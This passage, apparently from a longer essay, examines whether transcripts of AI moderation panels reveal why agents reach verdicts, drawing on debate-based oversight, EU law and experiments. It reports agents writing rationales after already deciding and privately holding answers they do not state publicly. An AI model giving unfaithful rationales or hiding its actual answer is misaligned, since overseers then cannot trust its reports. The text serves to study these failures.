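Courts object when a decision rests on an unexplained flag. Biltgen (2024), in a speech on automated decisions, recalls a case in which Spain refused visas and entry to relatives of EU citizens solely because a shared European database contained alerts about them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Spain because nothing indicated the reasons for the alerts. A moderation filter's flag is similar to these alerts, but Spain's reliance on them was known. If a panel removes a flagged post and then writes a fluent paragraph about ethnicity, the post's author can contest the paragraph but may never learn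 about the flag.

The comparison with courts also makes panels look better than they are. Lawyers cite a court's reasons in later cases, and they expect a judge who decides differently on similar facts to explain the difference. A panel usually starts afresh with each post, so the reasons it gives for one decision don't bind it in the next. A competent model can also defend either verdict on an ambiguous post, so a platform's ability to produce a valid reason every time is weak evidence that it decides well.

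### Debate as a test of claims

The idea of having AI systems debate in front of a judge comes from work on a different problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted people to be able to supervise systems whose answers are too complicated for them to check unaided. They proposed a game:

1. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
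3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
4. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. In its example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can settle the question without comparing every possible destination, because each agent has an incentive to raise the most damaging objection it can find.

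With one statement from each side, the condition for the first agent to win is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

where $q$ is the question, $x$ the first agent's argument, $y$ the second agent's rebuttal, and $H$ the judge's decision, which is 1 if the judge sides with the first agent. Applied to moderation, the condition is that some argument for removal survives every rebuttal. The formula contains nothing about why either agent holds its position, which is why this kind of debate fits the third view so well. Irving and colleagues extend it to longer exchanges by analogy with complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Judging answers directly reaches only NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

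In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, two agents saw the whole image, but the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One agent argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of digits correctly. When the agents chose the six pixels and the lying agent had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest agent won 88.9 percent of the time. Without that commitment, it won 74.4 percent of the time. The defender in the street example suggested that "them" could be weekend renters or foxes, but a stricter panel would make it commit to one reading.

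Most moderation panels differ from this design in ways that weaken the argument for them. They generally prompt existing models rather than train them to win debates, so the agents haven't been trained to find the strongest objections. Irving and colleagues also let both agents defend the same answer so that neither has to lie, whereas a panel with a prosecutor and a defender makes one of them argue the wrong side of every clear case. Irving and colleagues didn't intend the debate as an explanation either, and after training their system can answer without debating.

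The judge also needs facts that the agents can't falsify. These were the pixels in the digits experiment, and in moderation they are the post, the thread and the policy, which would have exposed the misquotation "another dirty family". A judge who has these facts can still go wrong. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a sound rebuttal of something they already believe, and they expect doubts about whether debate works for complex moral questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which is that debate rewards agents for persuading the judge, and this isn't always the same as informing them.

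### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you plan to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, yet most decision-support software works like Bluster. People tend either to ignore the software's recommendations or to follow them even when they are wrong. Miller argues that adding explanations has done little to help, partly because many people don't engage with them.

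His alternative, "evaluative AI", works like Prudence. The software may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which to examine, and the software supplies evidence for and against each. In Miller's example, the software highlights three of seven diagnoses as plausible for a skin lesion. When the doctor selects one, it shows that the lesion's location and colour support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape counts against it.

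This changes what the evidence is about. Miller notes that a conventional explanation helps the doctor work out why the machine gave its diagnosis, whereas evaluative AI helps the doctor work out what is causing the symptoms. The same contrast applies to the street post:

| | Explaining the verdict | Evaluating the post |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the panel answer "remove"? | Does this post break the rule? |
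| Possible answers | The wording, the filter's flag, the group's name | It demeans an ethnic group; it complains about renters; it is about foxes |
| Useful evidence | Tests on the panel | The thread, the author's replies, the policy |

A panel's transcript already contains much of what the right-hand column requires. A platform could withhold the verdict and show a human moderator the best argument for each side. A user whose post was removed could also use the defender's argument as a draft appeal.

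However, Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale, as most moderation decisions are. Evaluative AI therefore suits appeals and difficult cases better than the first pass over millions of posts. He also concedes that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignored explanations. Experiments have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people decided more accurately with such evidence, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried the idea with people reporting illegal posts.

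The system's workings still matter with evaluative AI, because something has to select the evidence. A panel might produce three arguments for keeping a post about a Polish family but only one for keeping the same post about a Somali family. A moderator could check all four arguments and find them sound without noticing that any were missing.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest thing to a legal version of the third view. Article 17, which appears in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, applies when a hosting service demotes a post as well as when it removes one. Besides the legal or contractual ground, why it applies and the routes to redress, the statement of reasons must cover:

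- what the restriction is and, where relevant, where it applies and for how long;
- the facts and circumstances the service relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a user's report or on its own initiative;
- where applicable, any use of automated means, both in taking the decision and in detecting the content.

As far as the circumstances reasonably allow, the statement must be precise enough for the user to use those routes to redress effectively. The Act's standard for reasons is therefore whether they help someone contest the decision.

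Article 20 gives users, and people who reported a post that the platform left up, at least six months to complain to an online platform electronically and free of charge. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and give a reasoned decision. It must reverse the original decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to consider the content neither illegal nor against its terms. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means, so a panel of AI agents could help with an appeal but couldn't lawfully decide it alone.

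Neither article explicitly requires a causal account of how a model reached its verdict. The explanation of the ground concerns how the post relates to the rule. The Act requires the same kind of reason from public authorities. Under Article 9, in the text published by the Council of the EU, an authority that orders a platform to act against illegal content must explain why the content is illegal by reference to specific legal provisions. A complaint under Article 20 likewise succeeds by showing that the post broke no rule. The listed grounds for reversal do not include a mismatch between the platform's stated reason and its real one.

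The requirements about facts relied on and automated means do concern how the decision was made. If the filter's flag determined the outcome, a statement that omitted the flag would be hard to reconcile with them. But a platform could probably comply by disclosing that one automated system detected the post and another decided to remove it. The wording doesn't clearly require the platform to find out, let alone disclose, that the word "Somali" changed the decision.

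Data-protection law can require more. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to giving the result of a counterfactual test. But this right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and many post removals may not qualify.

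### Disagreement as a reason to call a human

Transcripts can also be useful even if their rationales aren't faithful. If agents with different priorities can't agree about a post, people may not agree about it either, and the platform can send it to a human moderator. Wawer and Chudziak tested this in *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans* (2026) with 600 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which preserves each human annotator's ratings. They used equal numbers of posts with low, medium and high disagreement among annotators.

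Five agents running on the same model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each post independently. Their prompts told them to emphasise preventing harm, context, community norms, free expression or legal standards. Each wrote its reasoning and answered "keep" or "remove". Software then turned each piece of reasoning into a vector and averaged the similarity over all ten pairs of agents:

$$S(x)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sim}(r_i,r_j)$$

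Here $N$ is the number of agents, $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reasoning, and sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors. The reasoning counted as similar if the average was at least 0.72. Cases fell into four types, depending on whether the reasoning was similar and whether the verdicts agreed. Wawer and Chudziak expected people to disagree most about cases of convergent disagreement, in which the agents reason alike but reach different verdicts, because these might indicate a conflict of values rather than a misunderstanding.

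In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) repeated the experiment on 1,000 test posts with GPT-5.4-Nano. They counted the agents as agreeing if at least four of the five gave the same verdict. The table shows the number of posts of each type in the two studies, followed by the average disagreement among human annotators on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Type | Reasoning | Verdicts | 600-post study | 1,000-post study |
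|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent agreement | Similar | Agree | 23 (0.67) | 41 (0.59) |
| Divergent agreement | Different | Agree | 131 (0.36) | 197 (0.34) |
| Divergent disagreement | Different | Disagree | 361 (0.76) | 635 (0.73) |
| Convergent disagreement | Similar | Disagree | 85 (0.81) | 127 (0.81) |

In the first study, posts on which the agents' verdicts agreed differed clearly from posts on which they didn't, but the difference between the two kinds of disagreement was not statistically significant. Escalating both kinds would have sent 446 of the 600 posts to human moderators, saving them little time. The four types identified high-disagreement posts with an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a method that used only how different the agents' reasoning was. Sending every post to a human would also have scored 0.50, because a third of the sample had high disagreement.

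The second study supports the idea better. Its task was to find the quarter of posts on which annotators disagreed most, and flagging every post would have scored about 0.40.

| Signal | F1 |
|---|---|
| Four types of agreement and disagreement | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on human disagreement | 0.56 |
| Difference in reasoning only | 0.51 |
| Split of the five votes | 0.50 |
| One agent's stated confidence | 0.47 |

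The advantage over the difference in reasoning persisted with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M3, but disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt. The rule that produced the best score was presumably narrower than "escalate every disagreement", since flagging all 762 disagreements could not have scored above 0.49 if the target group contained 250 posts.

Whether the agents' reasoning caused their votes doesn't matter for routing posts, because the similarity score only has to predict human disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that the justifications may be post hoc. Faithfulness does matter if the platform tells the moderator why a post needs review. The poster for the first study presents the types' main advantage as diagnostic, because they explain why escalation is warranted. But a message such as "the agents understood the post alike and weighed its harms differently" is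 a claim about the agents' reasoning, and similar wording doesn't establish it. *Knowing When to Escalate* doesn't repeat the diagnostic claim. In one of its examples, a post complains that "these people" have lost their grip on reality and are wrecking what the writer's side built. The agents may have split over values, or because nothing in the post identifies "these people", and the method can't determine which.

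Neither study checked whether human review improved the decisions on escalated posts. The rule for automatic decisions also looks doubtful. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) treats convergent agreement, where the agents reach the same verdict by similar reasoning, as the easiest case to automate. Yet in all three papers, annotators disagreed much more about these posts than about posts on which the agents reached the same verdict by different reasoning. The group is small, at most 41 posts, but nothing in the results suggests that it is the safest to automate.

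A single model's reasoning may provide a similar signal. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025) reports that models wrote longer chains of thought for the kinds of moderation decision that people found difficult, and suggests using length to choose cases for human review. This method could also work even if the reasoning were unfaithful.

### Two posts in two dialects

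Disagreement among agents can't reveal a bias that they all share. In an invented case, a platform's policy forbids personal insults but allows heated disagreement. After a local referendum, one user writes, "You're an idiot if you think that vote was fair. Give it a rest." Another writes in Scots, "Yer a numpty if ye think that vote wis fair. Gie it a rest." The panel unanimously leaves up the first post and removes the second, with these rationales:

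> The comment with "idiot" was kept. The word is sharp, but the comment is about whether the vote was fair, and the policy allows heated disagreement. The comment with "numpty" was removed because the word is a personal insult aimed at another user, which the policy forbids.

Each rationale holds up when checked, because it quotes the post accurately, cites a real part of the policy and supports a verdict that a reasonable moderator could have reached. But if rewriting the Scots post in standard English reliably changes the verdict to "keep", then the verdict depended on the dialect, which neither rationale mentions.

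The user who wrote in Scots can complain under Article 20, but the reviewer will probably see only a post containing an insult and uphold the removal. To argue unequal treatment, the user would have to come across the other post by chance. In court, a lawyer could search for similar cases and cite them.

Defenders of the third view can reply that a reason justifies a decision only if the platform applies it to similar cases. If a platform removes a post for using "numpty", it should also remove posts that use "idiot". This standard is sensible, but defenders who adopt it must give up the idea that anyone can check a justification with only the post and the policy. The reviewer also needs to see decisions on similar posts, and a platform that wanted meaningful appeals could supply the closest ones automatically.

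The more common reply is that audits of outcomes should catch unequal treatment. An auditor could collect 1,000 posts in Scots, have people fluent in both dialects write equivalents in standard English, and run the panel on all of them. If it removed 300 of the Scots posts and 180 of the equivalents, then, apart from random variation between runs, dialect changed the verdict on at least 120 pairs. Establishing equivalence would be the hard part, since some people hear "numpty" as gentler than "idiot". The Act gives such audits some legal basis, because platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks and undergo independent audits, as Sekwenz and colleagues note. The public database of statements of reasons would help little on its own, because it covers restrictions and so would not include the post that stayed up.

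This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but accepting it means conceding a good deal. If only a comparison of outcomes can reveal unequal treatment, a platform can't offer its transcripts as evidence that it treats people equally, however many of them pass checks. And although an audit might establish that dialect decided at least 120 cases in a sample, a user whose post came down last week still wouldn't know whether dialect decided theirs, and their statement of reasons wouldn't help them find out.

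Audits also find only the disparities that someone thinks to look for. An auditor who compares posts about different nationalities will miss a penalty for posts written in Scots, whereas a faithful rationale that mentioned dialect could have alerted them to it. Even after an audit finds the gap, engineers need to know what caused the verdicts before they can choose a fix. The filter may flag Scots more often, one agent may rate it as more hostile and persuade the others, or the judge may treat it as more hostile whatever the agents write, and each fault needs a different fix.

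## Does the transcript show what changed an agent's mind?

In the invented case of the street post, the moderator agent changed its decision from "unsure" to "remove" after a message about how residents have used such lines. People who value transcripts would call that persuasion, while sceptics would want proof that the message, and specifically its argument, caused the change. Several recent experiments are relevant, although they used exam questions, opinion polls and moral dilemmas rather than posts awaiting moderation.

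### Changes of answer without a discussion

Language models often change an answer just because they have to answer again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered difficult multiple-choice questions separately. Whenever they disagreed, each answered again under three conditions: with nothing new to read, with the other copies' answers, and with the other copies' answers and reasoning.

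The agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they had nothing new to read, 47 percent when they saw the others' answers, and 51 percent when they saw the reasoning as well. More than half of the changes that followed the others' answers (1,342 of 2,436) came from agents that also changed when they had nothing new to read, though not always to the same answer. In a transcript, however, every change in the last two conditions would look like a response to the other agents.

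Models differ in how often they change their answers when given nothing new to read. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. The wording of the request also matters. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o changed 9 percent of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 17 percent after an instruction to reconsider. Frequent answer changes in a transcript may therefore come from an unstable model or a leading prompt, and the messages would not reveal this.

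### Answers settled on reading

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, looked for the point at which a changed answer becomes predictable. They assembled 2,400 questions: 800 on knowledge and reasoning, 800 on values and moral judgment, and 800 on safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. They tested three open-weight models of 8 to 10 billion parameters. In each debate, three copies of one model answered alone, then debated for three rounds, reading one another's latest responses in each. They also ran a reflection control with the same number of rounds.

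Their version of the forced early answer has five steps:

1. Find the responses in which an agent's answer differs from its answer in the previous round.
2. Give the model everything the agent had read before it wrote that response, but none of the reasoning it then wrote.
3. Add the opening of a final-answer line, so that the model has to choose an option immediately.
4. Check whether the most probable option is the one the agent eventually chose.
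5. Repeat with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the agent's reasoning restored.

Suppose the moderator agent answered "keep" in one round and "remove" in the next. If "remove" is already the most probable option at step 4, the agent had settled on its new answer before it wrote any of its rationale. The table shows how often this happened among changed answers.

| Model | Settled on reading, debate (%) | Settled on reading, reflection (%) |
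|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

An agent that reflects alone has nothing new to read, so if it is forced to answer before writing, it usually repeats its old answer. When it does change its mind, it usually does so while writing. In debate, about half to two thirds of the changes came before the agent started writing. Because some questions produced more changes than others, Batra and colleagues also compared debate with reflection on the same questions. The difference was 41 percentage points for Qwen, 36 for Gemma and only 16 for Llama.

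The values questions resemble moderation more than the science questions do. On Qwen, 75 to 78 percent of the changes on ethical frameworks and moral trade-offs were settled on reading, compared with 65.4 percent overall. Many of these questions have only two options, which makes a match easier because an agent that drops its old answer has only one other to choose.

Batra and colleagues ran two controls on Qwen, placing other text where the agent's own reasoning would have been.

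| Text before the forced answer | Debate (%) | Reflection (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 22.3 | 43.1 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 62.9 | 15.6 | 47.3 |
| The model's reasoning about another question | 52.6 | 48.0 | 4.6 |

The filler made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on how much text comes before the answer. Unrelated reasoning nearly closed the gap between debate and reflection, and Batra and colleagues conclude that text that only resembles reasoning doesn't preserve the effect of debate. But most of the change was in the reflection figure, which rose by about 26 points, while the debate figure fell by only 13. More than half of the changed answers in debate were still predictable after the model had read unrelated reasoning. Perhaps the unrelated text made the agents less likely to repeat their old answers, which on a two-option question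 would be enough to produce the new one.

### What an early answer proves

These results seem to support the sceptics. If an agent settles on "remove" and then writes three sentences about ethnicity, those sentences did not produce the answer, so they lack what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness.

A rationale written after the agent has settled on a decision may still be faithful. The moderator agent could have read the message about how residents use such lines, settled on "remove" because of that argument, and then accurately given the argument as its rationale. It could also have written the same rationale after settling on "remove" because another agent had said "remove". Forcing an early answer would give the same result in both cases, so early commitment does not prove that a rationale is unfaithful.

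The comparison with reflection also gives the other side some support, because it shows that the messages affected the answers. Batra and colleagues confirmed this inside the models by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text, so that an agent could not draw on messages from agents that disagreed with it. When they blocked every available path, the messages' effect on the answer disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell by 80 percent in Qwen, which has another internal route for carrying text forward. The messages an agent reads in a debate can therefore help produce its answer even when the rationale it writes does not. To explain a change of answer, an auditor should start with the messages the agent received rather than its rationale.

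The method has limits too. A model that is forced to give an answer may still revise it later, and roughly a third to a half of the changes in debate could not be predicted when the agent had just finished reading. The main figures also cover only responses in which the written answer changed, so they leave out cases where an agent would have switched if forced to answer at once but returned to its old answer while writing.

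Such cases may be common on contested questions. When Qwen agents debated public policy and moral trade-offs, the answers read from the model's probabilities changed 15 to 20 points more often than the agents' written answers did. This may be because writing sometimes restored the earlier answer, in which case the written reasoning did affect the outcome. But on the same topics, the answers read from the probabilities changed up to 19 points less often in debate than without communication, so something other than the peers' messages must have caused many of these changes.

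### The argument or the conclusion

Whether an early answer counts against the rationale depends on what the agent took from the message. Batra and colleagues therefore split the messages in two. They showed an agent only its peers' final answers, or only their reasoning with the final-answer line removed, and measured the change in

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

where $X$ is the agent's own previous answer and $Y$ is the answer of a peer that disagrees. On Qwen, the answers alone raised $m$ by 0.59 on average, the reasoning alone by 1.31, and the whole message by 1.95.

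Suppose the moderator agent gives "keep" a probability of 80 percent and "remove" 20 percent. A rise of 0.59 takes "remove" to about 31 percent, a rise of 1.31 to 48 percent, and a rise of 1.95 to 64 percent. In this example, neither part of the message would change the verdict by itself, but the whole message would.

The reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the sum of the two separate effects on Qwen and 60 percent on Gemma. On values questions, its share was 66 to 70 percent across the three models. On safety questions, Qwen's agents moved less (the whole message raised $m$ by 1.23), but the reasoning's share was 72 percent. These shares are approximate measures of influence because the separate effects didn't add up to the effect of the whole message. Their sum was much smaller on Llama and larger on Gemma.

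This is some of the best evidence that arguments matter in a debate, and it supports inspecting the transcript. Its weakness is that reasoning usually reveals its conclusion. An agent that reads "residents have long used this line against minority families, which makes it demeaning" can infer that the answer is "remove" without a final line saying so. Some of the effect that Batra and colleagues attribute to reasoning may therefore come from the conclusion inside it.

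By contrast, Hao and colleagues found that a peer's answer was often enough to change an agent's answer without the reasoning. They took the 3,277 cases in which an agent kept its answer when it had nothing new to read. In 960 of these (29.3 percent), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers. In another 487, it switched only when it also saw their reasoning. By this count, answers alone were enough for about two thirds of the switches. But the count favours answers over reasoning, because the first group includes any agent that would have switched in response to either one. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also found that answers without a rationale changed models' answers, and that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled models more than peers who agreed on a correct answer helped them.

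An argument can change an agent's answer without being a good argument. Of the 487 switches that required reasoning, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Its agents solved logic puzzles about who is lying, and another model rated the soundness of each argument. When agents followed sound arguments, they ended up correct more than 90 percent of the time. When they did not, most models were correct less than 55 percent of the time. But the sound argument in a logic puzzle usually has the right conclusion, so an agent that picked that conclusion for some other reason would also appear to have followed the argument.

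An agent's answer can also depend on who appears to have written a message. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses without changing the words, so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous opinion. The swap shifted $m$ toward that text's answer by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma, which multiplies the odds by between two and four. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect.

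How the peer was described also mattered. Telling an agent that a peer had a strong track record rather than a poor one raised $m$ by between 0.56 and 1.91, depending on the model. Calling the peer a professor rather than a member of the public raised it by 0.79 on Gemma but by less than 0.1 on the other two models. If a moderation panel introduces one agent as usually right about hate speech, the other agents may give its messages more weight than the arguments in the transcript can explain. A rationale that cited only the argument would then be incomplete, even if it repeated the message accurately.

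### Heated debates and steady answers

A transcript full of objections gives the impression that the agents reconsidered. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested whether they do, using 50 opinion questions from international surveys. These questions have no correct answers, so they resemble disputed posts more than exam questions do. The agents included three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. Most were much stronger than the models in the experiments by Batra and colleagues.

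On every turn, the prompt included an instruction to be friendly (seek common ground) or hostile (stress-test each position), or no instruction about tone. The agent wrote a reply, reported how far it agreed with its peer, and gave its current answer to the survey question. The table shows the results for debates between two agents.

| Agents | Strong agreement, friendly (%) | Strong agreement, hostile (%) | Answer changed per turn (%) |
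|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Same family | 81.0 | 19.3 | 5.2 |
| Different families | 70.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

The tone instruction greatly changed how much agreement the agents reported, and a separate model that read only the messages mostly confirmed their reports. But their answers hardly changed; in debates between two or three agents, the last recorded answer matched the first in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons. The amount of conflict in a transcript may reflect the prompt more than any doubt about the answer, so three rounds of attacks between a prosecutor and a defender don't necessarily mean that the case was close.

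These figures partly reflect how little the agents disagreed. Without a tone instruction, they reported strong agreement with 65 to 92 percent of the messages they answered, and an agent has no reason to change its answer when its peer agrees with it. Qian's breakdown implies that when a peer disagreed, agents changed their answers about a fifth of the time if both models came from the same family and about a tenth of the time if they didn't.

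Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent then disagreed more often in its reply (76 percent of the time, up from 26), but changed its answer in only 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in the ordinary debates. Many of the instructed agents would otherwise have agreed, so their arguments may have been poor.

When criticized, Qwen3.8-27B kept its answer but endorsed its earlier reasons less fully. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, it was asked to rate its own earlier statement on a scale from 1 to 7. Its average rating was 6.74 after neutral filler and 5.81 after a peer's argument. This change would not appear in a panel's final labels, though it might appear in the panel's messages.

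When an agent reported strong agreement with a peer's objection, it changed its answer every time if the models belonged to one family, and 55 percent of the time if they came from different families. These percentages rest on only 16 to 20 turns each, but they suggest that a concession such as "you're right, I had missed that" often accompanies a real change of answer. This supports how Park and colleagues use concessions in their hate-speech debates. It doesn't establish that the objection caused the change. The agent also wrote its reply and its answer together, which would tend to make the two consistent.

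### Private answers and public statements

An agent may give a different answer when no other agent can read it. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this in group chats where ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In the condition with the widest gap between private and public answers, three participants kept pressing a false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate call hidden from its peers. A language model then labelled what the agent had written in the chat as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false answer.

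Averaged over six models and three sets of questions, the agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 percent of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7 percent. When agents privately gave the false answer, they publicly endorsed it in 34.3 percent of cases, ignored it in 36.6 percent, hedged in 21.2 percent and rejected it in 7.4 percent. In one chat about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent privately gave the false answer, Orchies, both before and after a round. In the chat, it only remarked on how many participants had mentioned Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy.

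The private question came after the round, so an agent might have changed its answer after posting its message. Huang and colleagues checked this by taking agents that spoke first in a round and using their private answers from just before it, so that no other message came in between. The figures barely changed, at 50.7 percent private and 19.8 percent public. They also checked whether the agents were merely reporting what the group had said, by asking them for the answer they themselves believed to be correct. The agents kept 86.4 percent of their false answers.

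The public figure may be too low, because implicit endorsements are easy to miss in casual chat. The agents also did not have to take a position, whereas in most moderation panels every agent is asked for a label in each round. Recording those labels should narrow the gap between private and public answers. But because the other agents will read the label, it can still differ from what the agent would answer privately.

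Agents can also agree with a group in public while keeping their own answer in private, which Huang and colleagues note is what most earlier studies found. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that gave in to a majority still internally represented the fact behind their original answer. A transcript can therefore overstate how far an agent's view has moved when the agent agrees, or understate it when the agent stays silent. The simplest remedy for a moderation panel is to ask each agent for a private label before and after every round and store it with the messages.

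### When three agents count as one

Readers naturally give more weight to a verdict that three agents share. That is reasonable if the agents make their mistakes independently, but agents that have read one another's messages may make the same mistake together. Batra and colleagues express the loss as a number of effective independent voters:

$$n = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between whether one agent is right and whether another is. As $\rho$ rises from 0 (the agents err independently) to 1 (they are always right or wrong together), $n$ falls from 3 to 1. At $\rho=0.9$, $n=3/2.8$, or about 1.07.

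On the questions with reference answers, all three models had a value of 1.07 after three rounds of debate. After three rounds of reflection, the values were 1.31 for Qwen, 1.62 for Llama and 1.27 for Gemma. Copies of one model therefore share many errors before they communicate, and discussion removes most of the remaining independence. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the values after twelve rounds were between 1.02 and 1.07 in debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 in reflection.

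A low value doesn't necessarily mean that the debate did harm, because the correlation would also be high if two agents corrected the third on every question and all three were right together. It is more worrying that all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection, by 3.1 points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama. On Llama, these errors rose from 5.4 to 12.8 percent on values questions and from 16.0 to 19.8 percent on safety questions. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, the dissenting agent had switched to the majority's original answer in 73 to 83 percent of cases.

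Debate reduced disagreement most on topics that people would expect to be contested. On Qwen, it raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy, compared with reflection. It made almost no difference on clear moral norms and direct requests for harmful help, where the agents already agreed. Wawer and Chudziak, who propose sending posts to human moderators when agents disagree, had their agents judge each post independently. If the agents had discussed the posts first, many of the contested ones might have looked settled. A platform that uses disagreement this way should therefore record the agents' labels before they discuss a post.

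Longer transcripts are not evidence of more deliberation either. In the twelve-round debates, agents kept writing in the later rounds, but few changed their answers. On Llama, the rate at which agents referred to their peers even rose from 39 to 60 percent as the debate went on. An auditor who counted these references would think the agents were paying more attention to one another.

### From test questions to posts

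The exact percentages probably don't carry over to moderation. Batra and colleagues used small models, and weaker models seem to give in more easily. In the logic puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered from a wrong majority 34.4 percent of the time, but its smaller version, Flash-Lite, did so only 3.6 percent of the time in one of the teams. Qian's stronger agents rarely changed their answers. Agents built on a current frontier model may therefore change their answers less often. It is harder to predict whether the remaining changes would be settled on reading, but Lanham and colleagues found that more capable models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, which suggests that many would be.

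The moral and policy questions are a better guide to moderation than the factual ones, but they still differ from it. In each, an agent reads a dilemma of a sentence or two and chooses between two options. Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, wrote many of them, and no independent person has checked which ones are truly contested. Batra and colleagues print no sample question in which an agent must apply a written policy to somebody else's post, a task that may depend more on written reasoning.

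Moderation panels also give their agents different jobs, whereas all three agents in the debates that Batra and colleagues ran had the same instructions and could change sides. A prosecutor that must argue for removal was assigned its position, so we learn nothing from the fact that it never changes it. A judge that reads the transcript once has no earlier answer to change, and if it settles on a verdict before it writes the rationale, that is to be expected, because it has already read the arguments.

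### An experiment that would decide the point

To test whether an agent's rationale matches what changed its answer, a tester has to vary the argument and the conclusion separately, then compare the rationale with the result. Hao and colleagues' design does most of this, because its conditions separate rethinking, conclusions and reasoning. But their categories describe only the agents' answers, so a tester would still need to check the reasons the agents give.

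In a hypothetical test, the moderator agent first answers "keep" on 100 posts like the one about the street. For each post, the tester restarts from that answer four times, changing only what the agent reads next.

| What the agent reads | Switches to "remove" | Rationales for "remove" that cite the history of such remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 | 1 |
| "Remove", with no argument | 30 | 2 |
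| "Remove", with an irrelevant argument | 31 | 2 |
| "Remove", with the argument about history | 45 | 43 |

The agent switched on 45 posts when it saw the argument and on 30 when it saw only the conclusion, so the argument made a difference. But 43 of the 45 rationales cite the argument, so nearly every transcript from the last row would look like a record of persuasion. If the 30 posts that switched on the conclusion alone are among the 45, at least 28 of those 43 rationales cite an argument that the agent did not need in order to switch.

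Even this would not prove those 28 rationales false, because an argument can contribute to a decision that the conclusion alone would also have produced. The tester would therefore add a message with the same argument about history but the conclusion "keep". If the moderator agent still moves to "remove", it is responding to the argument, and a rationale that cites the argument is probably accurate. If it adopts whichever conclusion the message contains, it is responding to the conclusion.

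Forcing the agent to answer early would also show when it reached its verdict. If it settles on "remove" when it reads the argument about history, but not when it reads only the conclusion, then its early commitment is evidence that the argument persuaded it quickly. The tester could run all of these tests on a closed commercial model by asking for one-word verdicts, but without access to the model's probabilities, they would need to run each condition many times.

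## Does the verdict depend on what the agents wrote?

Even when messages change the agents' answers, the verdict comes from a further step that may use little of what the agents wrote. The table compares five ways a panel can decide.

| How the panel decides | Text that can change the verdict | Text that cannot |
|---|---|---|
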